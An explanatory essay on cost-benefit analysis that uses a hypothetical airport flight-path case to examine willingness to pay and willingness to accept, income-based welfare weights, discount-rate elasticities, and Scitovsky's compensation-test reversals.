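# Willingness to Pay, Corrected Preferences and the Limits of Preference Aggregation

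## Preferences, willingness to pay and cost-benefit analysis

Preference aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking of a group's options. Elections do this with votes, and governments choosing between roads, safety rules or pollution limits often do it with money. Their analysts estimate how much each affected person would pay for a policy, or would need to be paid to accept it, and then add up the amounts. This method, called cost-benefit analysis, is routine. British departments proposing significant public spending must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which recommends cost-benefit analysis for the detailed comparison of options. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) names willingness to pay as the agency's preferred measure of benefits.

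Economists and philosophers have two main objections to the procedure. Adding up money seems to give richer people more say. The procedure also counts preferences as they are, including those that rest on mistakes, are malicious or concern other people's lives. Attempts to fix either fault are limited by theorems about what any preference-based method can rank. Developers who train AI systems on the preferences of many people now face the same problem.

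A hypothetical case illustrates most of the difficulties. An airport authority can move a flight path from a richer district to a poorer one with the same number of households. Each richer household would pay £900 to be rid of the aircraft, and each poorer household would need £200 to accept them. For each pair of households, one from each district, the net gain is £900 − £200 = £700, so an analyst who simply adds these amounts will recommend the move.

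Britain tried something close to this in the late 1960s, when noise in parts of west London was becoming intolerable and the Labour government appointed the Roskill Commission to recommend a site for a four-runway airport. Duncan Needham writes for the History & Policy network that the commission's use of the latest cost-benefit techniques drew favourable comment, but its choice of Cublington as the site did not.

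### Preferences and utility

"Prefer" has several meanings in ordinary English. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes enjoying one thing more than another, judging one thing better than another, favouring someone (as in a hiring preference) and simply choosing. He argues that preferences in economics are mostly total comparative judgments, in which a person ranks one option above another after considering everything they think relevant. A householder who would enjoy the quiet may still prefer that the aircraft stay, because she thinks it unfair to push the noise onto someone else. Her preference therefore already includes her moral views, just as a neighbour's may include spite. Cost-benefit analysis mostly uses unrefined preferences, which are preferences as people state them or show them in their choices, with nothing corrected or removed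 by the analyst.

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also assume transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and it is controversial how far people can compare environmental damage with a loss of money. Someone who cannot make that comparison has no willingness to pay to report, though she may well give a number when surveyed.

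If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, an economist can usually represent them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options she prefers. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three options then carry the same information as scores of 500, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also represents the size of the gaps between options.

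The standard way to measure the gaps between ranked options is to use gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose that a person prefers silence to a few flights a day, and a few flights to many, and that she is indifferent between a few flights for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of silence and a 20% chance of many flights. Set silence at 1 and many flights at 0. A few flights then scores 0.8, so for her the step from many flights to a few is four times as large as the step from a few to silence. But the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, and each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. So even cardinal utility does not by itself support an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgment that one person gains more than another or is better off.

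Many economists would rather not make such comparisons. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should keep to rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. But rankings alone are hard to combine. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine them while meeting a few modest-looking conditions. Much of the appeal of willingness to pay is that it turns each person's ranking into a number that an analyst can add to others without measuring utility.

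### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get a change. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to put up with one. In the flight-path case both figures are what the economist John Hicks called the compensating variation: the sum of money that, once the change has happened, would put the person back at exactly the utility she started from. For a richer household with income y, the £900 solves

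u(y − 900, quiet) = u(y, noise)

and for a poorer household, with its own income y, the £200 solves

u(y + 200, noise) = u(y, quiet).

Each equation needs only ordinal information. It places two situations level in one household's ranking and is silent on how high that level is.

Hicks's companion measure, the equivalent variation, is the sum of money that would affect a person's utility as much as the change would, if the change did not happen. For the poorer household this is the most it would pay to keep the aircraft away. EPA expects WTP and WTA to differ negligibly when the sums are small relative to household wealth and substitutes are available, but accepts that the disparity is large for some environmental goods. *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Hammitt 2015) starts from estimated differences larger than standard theory can explain. Choosing a measure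 partly means choosing who starts out with the right. Pricing the poorer household's loss at its WTA treats the household as entitled to quiet, while using its WTP treats quiet as something it must buy. Its WTP will probably be lower, if only because nobody can pay more than they have.

Why should sums of money track preferences at all? For a single person there is a good answer, and Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, gives it in a few lines. Let a person's utility depend on her private consumption and on the quality of her environment. A small project improves the environment a little and costs her C. Her WTP for the improvement is its size, multiplied by her marginal utility of environmental quality and divided by her marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra unit of money adds to her well-being. If m stands for that marginal utility of income,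 the change in her utility works out as

dU = m × (WTP − C).

Nobody knows the value of m, a person's marginal utility of income, but it is positive and nearly constant across small projects. Multiplying each project's net WTP by m therefore doesn't change the ranking, and the project with the largest net WTP increases that person's utility the most. Two people can have different values of m, and nothing in their choices shows that the values are equal. Because m can vary with income, income affects how their WTP adds up.

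### How analysts measure it and add it up

Where a good is sold in a market, analysts can estimate WTP largely from prices. The height of the demand curve at a given quantity is the most anyone would pay for one more unit, and the area under the curve up to that quantity is total WTP. Most buyers would have paid more than the price, and the difference is their consumer surplus. The UK government tells its analysts to start from market prices and remove taxes and subsidies, which only transfer money. It tells them to use other evidence when a price is a poor guide to social value, for example when a supplier has market power, a good has harmful side effects on others, or a good is worse for its buyers than they realise.

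No market sells freedom from aircraft noise, so analysts have to estimate WTP for it indirectly. Revealed preference methods infer WTP from what people do in related markets. Hedonic pricing, for example, compares house prices across places that differ in some amenity. British guidance uses the example of green space, and a noise study would compare similar houses under and away from a flight path. The travel cost method values a free park by the time and money that visitors spend getting there. These methods have the advantage of using real decisions, but they rely on assumptions. According to EPA, these include that people have complete and stable preferences and all the relevant information. If a family viewed its house on a day when the wind had sent the planes another way, it may have lacked that information, and its purchase would show very little about how much it would pay to avoid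 noise.

Researchers using stated preference methods ask people what they prefer, usually in a survey that describes a hypothetical choice. They can tailor the questions to the policy and measure values that market behaviour does not reveal, such as the value people place on the survival of a species they will never see. The UK government regards these methods as potentially unreliable, because answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows them only where robust revealed preference data are unavailable. Its health department nevertheless uses surveys to value health outcomes.

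Analysts rarely have time for a new study, so they usually borrow a value from earlier research, typically multiplying an average person's figure by the number of people exposed. This shortcut can change the result. If the analyst uses one average noise value for both districts, the flight-path sum comes to zero, because as many households lose quiet as gain it. The sum comes to +£700 only when the analyst uses what households in each district would pay or accept.

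Once the analyst has expressed each effect in money, it is easy to discount the later ones and subtract total costs from total benefits. Neither government treats the answer as final. British officials must also consider effects they could not monetise, the risks, and who gains and loses, and they should not reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. However, as EPA points out, anything left out of the sum effectively has zero weight in the total, and the agency's recent practice has not always lived up to its guidelines. Milford (2026) describes a proposal to relax controls on commercial sterilisation plants in which EPA estimated the industry's savings but declined to quantify the health benefits that people would lose through more exposure to ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen.

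### The Pareto principle and the potential compensation test

No particular person gains the £700, so adding pounds across people needs a justification. Under the least controversial principle, Pareto's, one option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. A slightly stronger version also covers changes that some people prefer and nobody opposes, and economists call any such change a Pareto improvement. Few real policies qualify, because almost all of them leave somebody worse off, and the principle can't be used to judge whether those policies are better or worse than the alternative.

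In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed a weaker standard, the potential compensation test. In an appendix to its guidelines, EPA (2024) states it in two parts: the winners must be able to compensate the losers and still be better off, and the losers must be unable to pay the winners to give up the change and still be as well off as if it had gone ahead. The second part is included because a change and its reversal can both pass the first.

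If the aircraft move and no money changes hands, a richer household gains something worth £900 to it and a poorer household loses something worth £200 to it. The poorer household prefers the old route, so the move is not a Pareto improvement. If the richer household pays the poorer one £500, the richer household is still £400 better off and the poorer one is £300 better off, so both prefer the move with the payment to the old route. The same is true of any payment between £200 and £900, so the move passes the first part of the test. If people want more quiet as they grow richer, as they do with most goods, the poorer household would pay at most £200 to stop the move and the richer one would want at least £900 to forgo it, so the move also passes the second part.

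The move passes the test whether or not anyone pays compensation. Everyone prefers the move with a £500 payment to the old route, but half the households oppose the move without the payment.

Nyborg explains why governments mostly cannot compensate the losers in practice. Transfers cost money to administer, they change people's behaviour, and the law may not allow a government to take money from chosen individuals. The authority would also have to know each household's true loss, and a household that expects to be paid whatever loss it reports has reason to exaggerate. These obstacles make it hard to compensate people in full, but they do not show that hypothetical compensation is as good as actual compensation. Amartya Sen, in his essay on the discipline of cost-benefit analysis, lists reliance on willingness to pay and the sufficiency of potential compensation as separate features of the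 mainstream method. A government could accept the first without the second by measuring every gain and loss by WTP and WTA but refusing to act until the losers had been paid.

### Two jobs for a weight

Someone who dislikes the +£700 figure can change either how much each household counts or which of its preferences count. People use the word "weight" for both, and confusing the two causes problems.

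Distributional weights do the first job by multiplying each person's gains and losses in money by a number, which is usually higher for poorer people. If each pound counts five times when it belongs to a poorer household, the sum becomes £900 − (5 × £200) = −£100, and the recommendation is reversed. Any weight above 4.5 would reverse it. The UK government permits such weights if analysts also show the unweighted figures.

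The other job is to examine the reasons behind a household's figure. Suppose £300 of each richer household's £900 comes from a false belief that aircraft noise is cracking its roof tiles. An analyst using idealised preferences, the ones people would have with full information and clear reasoning, would cut the £900 to £600 and the sum to +£400. Or suppose the £300 comes from pleasure at the thought of people in the other district lying awake, which need not involve any factual error. Removing the £300 would then be exclusion, which means leaving a class of preferences out of the social count because of what they are about.

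Neither adjustment can replace the other. A distributional weight of five multiplies all of a poorer household's willingness to pay, including any part based on a mistake. If an analyst corrected every mistake in both districts, a pound would still count the same whoever held it.

### The case for unweighted willingness to pay

The case for the plain sum is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Much of it rests on consumer sovereignty, the principle that the values in the analysis should reflect the preferences of the people affected, not those of the analyst or the minister. Two neighbours on the same income may differ completely about noise. One would give up a holiday for a quiet garden, while the other sleeps through anything and would rather have the holiday. An official who valued quiet at £500 for every household would be wrong about both of them, and would provide quiet to people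 who would rather have had the money. WTP instead uses the rate at which each person would trade quiet for the other things she could buy.

Willingness to pay also measures how strongly people hold their preferences, which an ordinary vote cannot do. If a scheme costs 51 households £10 each and is worth £1,000 to each of 49 others, a majority will vote it down, although the losses total £510 and the gains £49,000. In the flight-path case, the vote is a tie. With one more house in the poorer district, the move would fail, even if the richer households stood to gain £90,000 each.

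The method also does not require the analyst to take a position on whether a quiet evening is better than a cheap flight, or on how anyone should live. This is a considerable attraction in a society where people disagree about such questions. Nyborg, who is a critic, also grants Cass Sunstein's point that counting effects simply and systematically helps to stop policymakers overlooking important ones. That seems right, though it supports counting in general and would apply equally to a weighted sum.

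How far the case applies depends on who pays. If the richer households were buying soundproofing for themselves, there would be little objection to using their WTP. They would be better off whenever it exceeded the cost, and Nyborg's derivation shows why utility need not be measured. When one group gains and another pays, Hammitt would have analysts ask openly whether the first group's gains are worth the second group's losses, and not obscure that question with a technical argument over WTP and WTA. The flight path raises this question, and consumer sovereignty does not answer it, because each household's trade-offs determine what quiet is worth to that household in pounds but not how a pound to one household compares with a pound to another.

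The unweighted sum treats the two pounds as equal. EPA presents the potential compensation test as a way for economists to avoid the ethical task of assigning relative weights to different people. But the unweighted sum still assigns weights, because it gives every pound a weight of one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, consider it now widely recognised that this sum is biased toward the wealthy.

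## Why willingness to pay gives richer people more weight

The bias follows from what willingness to pay measures, and a little algebra shows how large it is. Let Δu stand for the well-being that a household gains from a small improvement, such as fewer aircraft overhead. Paying its full WTP would exactly cancel that gain, and each pound it pays costs it m, its marginal utility of income, so

WTP × m = Δu, or WTP = Δu ÷ m.

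WTA for a small loss works the same way. An analyst who adds up these amounts is therefore calculating

(Δu₁ ÷ m₁) + (Δu₂ ÷ m₂) + (Δu₃ ÷ m₃) + …

and so multiplies each household's change in well-being by 1/m before adding it to the others'. An extra pound usually does less for someone who already has plenty of them, which means that m falls as income rises, and 1/m goes up. Nobody chose these multipliers. They come with the decision to count in money.

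The strength of the bias depends on how quickly m falls as income rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of marginal utility. An elasticity of 1.3 means that m falls by about 1.3% when income rises by 1%. Suppose households in the richer district of the flight-path case have £60,000 a year and those in the poorer district have £15,000. If the elasticity is 1, m is four times as high in the poorer district. If it is 1.3, m is about six times as high (4^1.3 ≈ 6.1), so an unweighted sum gives the same relief from noise about six times as much weight in the richer district.

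The richer household's £900 is 4.5 times the poorer household's £200. If noise mattered equally to both, the difference in income alone would make it six times as large at an elasticity of 1.3. So the poorer household loses more well-being from the aircraft than the richer household gains by getting rid of them. This assumes that a pound does the same good for any two households on the same income, and economists dispute whether anyone can establish that.

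The £200 is low because that much money makes a big difference to a household living on £15,000. It is a willingness to accept, so no budget limits it. The common explanation of the bias, that poor people cannot pay what they do not have, is true of WTP but does not apply to this figure.

### The British formula

If the trouble is that the sum divides each person's gain by m, the obvious remedy is to multiply by m again. The UK government has a formula for this:

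welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The formula follows from the algebra above. If the elasticity is constant at 1.3, marginal utility is proportional to 1 ÷ income^1.3. A group's weight is its marginal utility divided by that of a household on the national median income, so a group at the median gets a weight of one. The exponent is meant to be an estimate of the elasticity, taken from a review of international evidence.

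With a national median of £30,000, the richer district's weight is (30,000 ÷ 60,000)^1.3 ≈ 0.41 and the poorer district's is (30,000 ÷ 15,000)^1.3 ≈ 2.46. For each pair of households, the sum becomes

(0.41 × £900) − (2.46 × £200) ≈ £366 − £492 ≈ −£127,

with the last figure calculated before rounding. The unweighted sum was +£700, and a minister would see both numbers.

A single person on £15,000 lives better than a family of four on the same money, so analysts first adjust household incomes for size and composition. They then base the weight on the median income of the whole group, so a well-paid household in the poorer district gets the same weight of 2.46 as its neighbours. The UK government suggests testing how uncertainty about a group's median affects the result, which would be worth doing here. If the poorer district's true median were £19,000, £4,000 higher than estimated, its weight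 would fall to about 1.81 and the weighted sum would turn slightly positive, which would change the recommendation.

British officials don't have to do this for every proposal. A description is enough when the effects on different groups are small, but when they are significant, analysts should set out who gains and who loses, perhaps simply in money. The government asks for estimates of the effects on groups' welfare when a policy aims to redistribute or its distributional effects are very large.

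### The elasticity used for discounting

Governments also use this elasticity when they discount future benefits. They discount partly because people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra pound will do less for them. In *Discounting* (2026), HM Treasury set a discount rate of 3.5% by multiplying expected consumption growth of 2% a year by an elasticity of 1.0, then adding 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe. It cited published estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. If it had used 1.3, as it did for weights, the rate would have been 4.1%.

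British guidance in February 2026 therefore gave two answers to seemingly the same question of how much less a pound is worth to someone with more money. The two answers lead to opposite decisions about the flight path. With an exponent of 1.0, the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the sum is £450 − £400 = +£50, so the aircraft should move. An exponent of 1.3 makes the sum negative, so they should stay. The sign changes at an exponent of about 1.08.

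In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) noticed the mismatch and recommended 1.25 for both purposes. They put the plausible range for each at 1 to 1.5.

| Exponent | Weight on richer district | Weight on poorer district | Sum per pair of households | Where the exponent comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +£700 | Unweighted sum |
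| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | +£50 | HM Treasury, for discounting |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 2.38 | −£97 | Freeman and Groom, for both purposes |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 2.46 | −£127 | UK government, for weights |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.83 | −£247 | Top of Freeman and Groom's range |

Leaving the aircraft where they are comes out better across most of that range, but not at the bottom of it, so the weighted sum is less certain than a figure like −£127 suggests.

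The mismatch was worrying for a reason beyond tidiness. A higher elasticity gives more weight to poorer people today, but less weight to later benefits if future people are richer. A government that uses 1.3 within a generation and 1.0 between generations therefore gives the poor more weight than it would using 1.0 throughout, and the future more weight than it would using 1.3 throughout. It might be able to justify this, since Freeman and Groom describe the two parameters as conceptually similar, not identical, and recommend a common value partly for simplicity.

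The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that the government had since cut the headline discount rate to 3%, accepting 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. HM Treasury's page for *The Green Book* lists an update on 28 October 2026, described only as a change to the approach to discounting. This doesn't show whether the exponent for weights stayed at 1.3 or moved to 1.25, but either would give a negative sum for the flight path.

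### The American reversal

The United States allowed weights of this kind for about fifteen months. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses separately from the main calculation. A revision in November 2023 let them weight benefits and costs by income as well, and suggested an elasticity of 1.4, which would make the flight-path sum about −£187. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

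American agencies had long reduced the bias in another way. They value a given reduction in the risk of death at the same average figure for everybody, although richer people would pay more for it. Using one figure removes the effect of income from that benefit, but a dollar of cost still counts the same whether it falls on a shareholder or a cleaner.

Applying weights to an average value corrects for income twice, because the average has already removed the effect of income on each household's own figure, which the weights are meant to undo. Suppose an analyst gives every household in the flight-path case the average noise value of £550, so that the unweighted sum is zero, and then applies the British weights. The result is (0.41 × £550) − (2.46 × £550), or about −£1,130, which is far too low if the poorer households would have accepted £200.

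### Who bears the cost

Cass Sunstein's *Willingness to Pay vs. Welfare* (2007) argues that the case for using WTP depends on who pays for a regulation. Suppose a rule would make every household's drinking water safer and add £150 to its bill. A poorer household that would pay at most £100 for the improvement loses by its own reckoning, because it would rather spend the £150 on other things. A richer household's willingness to pay £400 doesn't change that. A regulator who raised the poorer household's £100 to a higher figure out of concern for the poor would be making it buy something it did not want at the price.

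If somebody else pays the £150, we can no longer judge the household's welfare by comparing £100 with £150. The household would gain from the rule, though less than it would from £150 in cash, which nobody is offering. Whether the rule is a good idea then depends on what the payer loses, and the difference in income between the payer and the household matters again.

It isn't always obvious which situation a regulator is in. Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor's *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?* (1995) examines American wages in the early twentieth century, when states were making employers pay more to injured workers. Employers passed a significant part of the cost on to some workers through lower wages, but less of it to union members. So laws that seemed to take money from employers and give it to workers had partly made workers buy insurance.

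Oren Bar-Gill gives a more formal account in *Willingness to Pay* (2021). He argues that, for anyone who cares about welfare, WTP is useful only as evidence of how much a policy helps people, and he asks how informative that evidence is. Because WTP = Δu ÷ m, a figure of £900 could come from a household with an ordinary income that badly wants quiet, or from a rich household that is only mildly bothered by the noise.

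When the household pays, though, Nyborg's derivation applies and m drops out. Its own WTP shows whether the policy is worth the cost to the household, and is better evidence of this than an average of other people's WTP. But if others bear the cost, the household's WTP is a poor measure of how strongly it benefits, and averaging may help by removing some of the noise from income.

In the flight-path case, richer households get the quiet without paying for it, and poorer households bear the noise. This differs sharply from Sunstein's drinking water example, where the people who benefit from the policy also pay for it.

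### Counting in life years instead of money

An analyst could add up gains and losses in money or in something else that people value, such as longevity. Fleurbaey and Hammitt argue that the choice of unit can change the ranking of policies, unless everyone would trade the two goods at the same rate.

Suppose that a richer household would give up £90,000 for one more year of life expectancy, and a poorer household £15,000. Getting rid of the aircraft is worth £900 to the richer household, which is equivalent to about 3.7 days of life. Putting up with them costs the poorer household £200, which is equivalent to about 4.9 days. Measured in life expectancy, moving the flight path produces a net loss of 1.2 days for each pair of households, even though the aircraft, incomes and preferences are the same as before. An economist would therefore call the move efficient when adding gains and losses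 in pounds, but inefficient when adding them in life years.

As with money, a sum in life years divides each person's change in well-being by the marginal utility of the unit, here a life year, so it gives more weight to people who would benefit less from an extra year. Those might include people who are seriously ill, and few would defend that weighting as a general principle. If the richer household valued a year at £60,000 instead of £90,000, the move would pass in life years too, because the ratio between the two households' values for a year would be less than the 4.5 to 1 ratio between their noise values.

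Fleurbaey and Hammitt conclude that choosing a unit, or a set of weights, is a normative decision that nobody can settle by measurement. This is a serious problem for the view that an unweighted sum measures efficiency and leaves fairness for separate treatment. If the amount of efficiency depends on the unit, whoever picks the unit has already judged whose gains count for more. This doesn't show that weighted sums are correct, because the choice of weights, such as those based on an exponent of 1.3, also needs defending.

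### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

Many economists accept that the plain sum favours the rich and still recommend it, because they think a government can help the poor more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by favouring them in its decisions on roads and airports. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but not Program Choice or Design* (1979), and Louis Kaplow extended it in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (2004).

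In the flight path example, if the airport authority moves the aircraft away from the richer district, the government can raise taxes on the richer households by £900 and cut them for the poorer households by £200. Every household is then as well off as it was under the old route, and the government has £700 left for each pair of richer and poorer households. If it shares that out, everybody gains. Keeping the aircraft over the richer district protects the poorer household from a £200 loss by denying the richer one a £900 gain. A tax transfer could give the poorer household the same £200 at a lower cost to the richer one, even if administration and lost effort used up three-quarters of the money.

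Hylland, Zeckhauser and Kaplow argue that favouring the poor in public projects discourages people from earning, which is the usual objection to taxes. If people get less quiet from the state as their incomes rise, they have less reason to earn more, just as they would under a higher income tax. Redistributing through the flight path would therefore discourage earning and also leave the quiet with households that value it less in money. Kaplow's version assumes that the tax change leaves people's reward for working unchanged, and that the project itself doesn't make them want to work more or less.

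The argument shows that large weights can have odd results, such as approving a benefit that no finance minister would design. Under the British formula, a pound to a household on £15,000 counts six times as much as a pound to one on £60,000. A scheme that took £6 from the richer household, gave £1 to the poorer one and wasted the other £5 would just about pass.

However, the argument requires the tax change to happen. Without it, the poorer households are £200 worse off, as they are whenever compensation stays hypothetical. Different people decide flight paths and income tax, and those who set income tax are unlikely to revise it because of a flight path.

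They could not easily compensate these households properly even if they tried. An income tax can treat households on £15,000 differently from households on £60,000, but it cannot single out the ones that hear the aircraft. Cutting tax by £200 for everyone on £15,000 would mostly help people who hear no new noise. A smaller cut, set to match the income group's average loss, would give the households that do hear the aircraft much less than they lost. Local taxes or grants for soundproofing would come closer to compensating the right households for their loss.

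Hicks had a different reason for not worrying about unpaid compensation. He thought that over many government decisions, the gains and losses would fall on different people, and almost everyone would come out ahead in the long run. That is plausible if the losers change at random, but much less so if the method of choosing favours the rich, because then the losers will tend to be the same people. After ten decisions like the flight path, the richer household has gained £9,000 and the poorer one has lost £2,000.

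The tax reply succeeds when a payment is actually available. Both households prefer the move with a £500 payment to the old route, and no weight would change that. An analyst should look for such an option before applying weights. If no payment will be made, the move benefits one household and harms the other, and the existence of an income tax does not determine how the authority should compare the gain with the loss.

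### Whose weights?

The economist Kip Viscusi makes a different objection, that the weights in official guidance are not society's. Officials take an exponent such as 1.3 from academic estimates, without a public vote, and a small change in it can reverse a decision, as the flight path example shows. If consumer sovereignty is the reason for using people's own valuations of quiet, it seems strange to multiply them by a number that those people might reject.

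The answer to Viscusi's objection depends partly on what the number represents. The UK government presents it as an estimate of how quickly the marginal utility of income falls. On that reading, the weights correct a distortion in using money to measure welfare, and the public's opinion of them is no more relevant than its opinion of the inflation rate. But Freeman and Groom call the same parameter inequality aversion, which suggests an ethical judgment about how much priority the worse off should have. Viscusi's objection is much stronger against weights based on such a judgment. Someone could agree that a pound does six times as much good in the poorer district without thinking the state should act on that, or could think the poor should have even more priority than the extra good would justify.

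One might look for society's weights in its tax system, which elected politicians chose. Nathaniel Hendren does something like this in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), which estimates what it costs the American government to get one more dollar to people at each income level, allowing for how taxes change their behaviour. He finds that gains to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. This also answers the worry about the wasteful £6 scheme, because the weights reflect what a transfer would actually cost. But even with a ratio of two, the poorer district's £200 would count as only £400, and the aircraft would still move.

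It is doubtful that such weights are society's, because a tax schedule also reflects lobbying, old compromises and guesses about how people will respond. And Hendren's weights measure how cheaply a government could help the poor by other means, which is useful if it intends to use those means.

The unweighted sum has no better claim to represent the public than the weighted one, since no electorate voted to give every pound a weight of one either. British analysts must show the two estimates together, which at least lets an elected minister see how much the result depends on the choice between them. Estimates for a range of exponents would show this better than an estimate for a single one.

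### Why transport appraisal rarely uses weights

Analysts also have trouble applying weights once they have agreed on them. Freeman and Groom found that British departments use them inconsistently, and recommended making them routine. The Department for Transport has been trying to do so with its own method, which it asked the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies at Leeds to review. The resulting report, Batley (2026), *Distribution Incidence Research*, concludes that the arguments for weighting are persuasive but the practical barriers are considerable. It also reports that official bodies around the world rarely use distributional weights, and never in transport.

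Analysts need to know recipients' incomes to weight benefits, but most transport models do not divide travellers by income. The reviewers found only a handful in Britain that do, and planners seldom run them because the extra detail can make them much slower. The income data are also limited. The National Travel Survey records income in wide bands and estimates many missing answers, and its sample is too small to describe groups such as rail commuters making journeys of a certain length from one town.

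To get round this, the department proposed giving each kind of journey, defined by mode, purpose and distance, a weight based on the average income of the people who make it. Batley is wary of this because incomes probably vary more among people making the same kind of trip than within an income band, so a single weight for all of them would hide much of the variation that weighting is supposed to capture. It would also not show how a scheme's benefits divide between richer and poorer travellers, which a minister would want to know.

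Even with perfect data on travellers, analysts would face the harder problem of working out who ends up better off from a new railway, since it may not be the people who use it. If the railway makes a town easier to reach, rents there may rise until landlords have most of the benefit. Some of it may also pass into wages or the prices of goods. Analysts can ignore this in an unweighted sum, where a pound counts the same wherever it ends up, but not in a weighted one. The reviewers tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes on in this way but could not produce figures that analysts could use.

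Rents could matter as much to the flight path. Suppose the poorer households are tenants whose landlords have incomes of £60,000. When the aircraft arrive, rents fall, and some of the £200 loss passes from tenant to landlord. The part that passes to the landlord has a weight of 0.41 instead of 2.46. Once a little under a third of the loss has passed to the landlords, the British formula again recommends moving the aircraft, even if the richer district's residents own their homes and keep their whole gain. The lower rent would still not fully compensate tenants who dislike noise more than most or who cannot easily move.

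Weights also complicate the ratio of benefits to costs. In an unweighted appraisal, a ratio above one means that a scheme's benefits exceed its costs in pounds. A weighted ratio is on a different scale, and the reviewers think officials can use it to rank schemes but not to rate a scheme by itself, because the ratio depends on the reference income. Suppose an analyst weights a road's benefits but not its cost to the taxpayer. If she measures incomes against a national mean of £36,000 instead of a median of £30,000, every weight rises by about 27%. The ratio rises by the same proportion even though the road is unchanged, while the ranking of roads stays the same.

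The reviewers think the best solution would be a model that traces how travellers' benefits pass into wages, prices and rents, and weights those benefits according to who finally receives them. They expect this to take several years. Until then, they would prefer the department to build transport models that separate travellers by income, and to apply weights only to the travellers.

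## How adding up willingness to pay can contradict itself

Even if everyone agreed that a pound should count the same whoever holds it, cost-benefit analysis would still have to rank policies consistently. A change passes the potential compensation test if the gainers could compensate the losers. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that this test sometimes ranks each of two options above the other.

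### Scitovsky's reversal

Two people share two goods, x and y. Person 1's utility is x + 2y, so a unit of y is worth two units of x to her. Person 2's utility is 2x + y, so a unit of x is worth two units of y to him. The table shows what they hold in two states, A and B, and one way to redistribute the goods in each state.

| | Person 1 holds | Person 2 holds | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
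|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2x | 1y | 2 | 1 |
| B's goods, redistributed | 2y | 1x | 4 | 2 |
| State B | 1x | 2y | 1 | 2 |
| A's goods, redistributed | 1y | 2x | 2 | 4 |

Moving from A to B lowers person 1's utility from 2 to 1 and raises person 2's from 1 to 2. The move passes the compensation test because B's goods could be redistributed to give person 1 a utility of 4 and person 2 a utility of 2, making both better off than at A. The move back from B to A also passes, because A's goods could be redistributed to give person 1 a utility of 2 and person 2 a utility of 4, making both better off than at B. The test uses only the order of each person's utilities.

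In this example, both people hold mostly what they like less and could gain by trading in either state. The contradiction can also arise without such gains from trade. Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that both allocations in Scitovsky's own example were efficient, meaning that no redistribution of the same goods could help one person without hurting the other.

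The reversal also occurs here when both states are efficient. In state C, which has the same total goods as A, person 1 holds 1x and 1y and person 2 holds 1x, so their utilities are 3 and 2. In state D, which has the same total goods as B, person 1 holds 1y and person 2 holds 1x and 1y, so their utilities are 2 and 3. If person 1 took 1.7y of D's goods and person 2 took the rest, their utilities would be 3.4 and 2.3, and both would prefer this to C. C's goods could likewise give them 2.3 and 3.4, which both would prefer to D. Person 1 does better in C than in D, but D contains more of the good she values more, so its goods can give her the same utility as in C and leave person 2 better off. Similarly, person 2 does better in D, but C's goods can give him the same utility as in D and leave person 1 better off.

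### When the status quo decides

The opposite failure occurs when neither option passes the test against the other. For example, suppose two households, East and West, have the same income, and one of them must live under the flight path.

| | WTP to be rid of the aircraft | WTA to put up with them |
|---|---|---|
| East | £400 | £700 |
| West | £300 | £500 |

If the aircraft fly over East, moving them is worth £400 to East and costs West £500, so the sum is −£100 and they should stay. If they fly over West, moving them is worth £300 to West and costs East £700, so the sum is −£400 and they should stay there too. An analyst would therefore recommend whichever route the airport already uses. East minds the noise more on both measures, but the analyst would still recommend keeping the aircraft over East if they started there.

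Sunstein (2025), in *Willingness To Pay*, observes that regulators tend to use WTP for things people don't own and WTA for things they do. This works well enough for a house or a car, but it is harder to apply to the quiet under a flight path, because people often disagree about who owns it.

The example also raises a problem for the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain without cost will reach the same efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. However long East and West bargained, neither would buy the right from the other. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, argues that the theorem is false and that there is no single efficient allocation, because the set of efficient allocations generally shifts with the distribution of income.

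### How large the gap is

How often the status quo wins in this way depends on the gap between WTA and WTP. If every household's WTA is r times its WTP, a move passes only if the gainer would pay more than r times what the loser would pay. Hammitt points out that a larger gap makes the two parts of the compensation test more likely to conflict, although the gap did not create the test's ambiguity.

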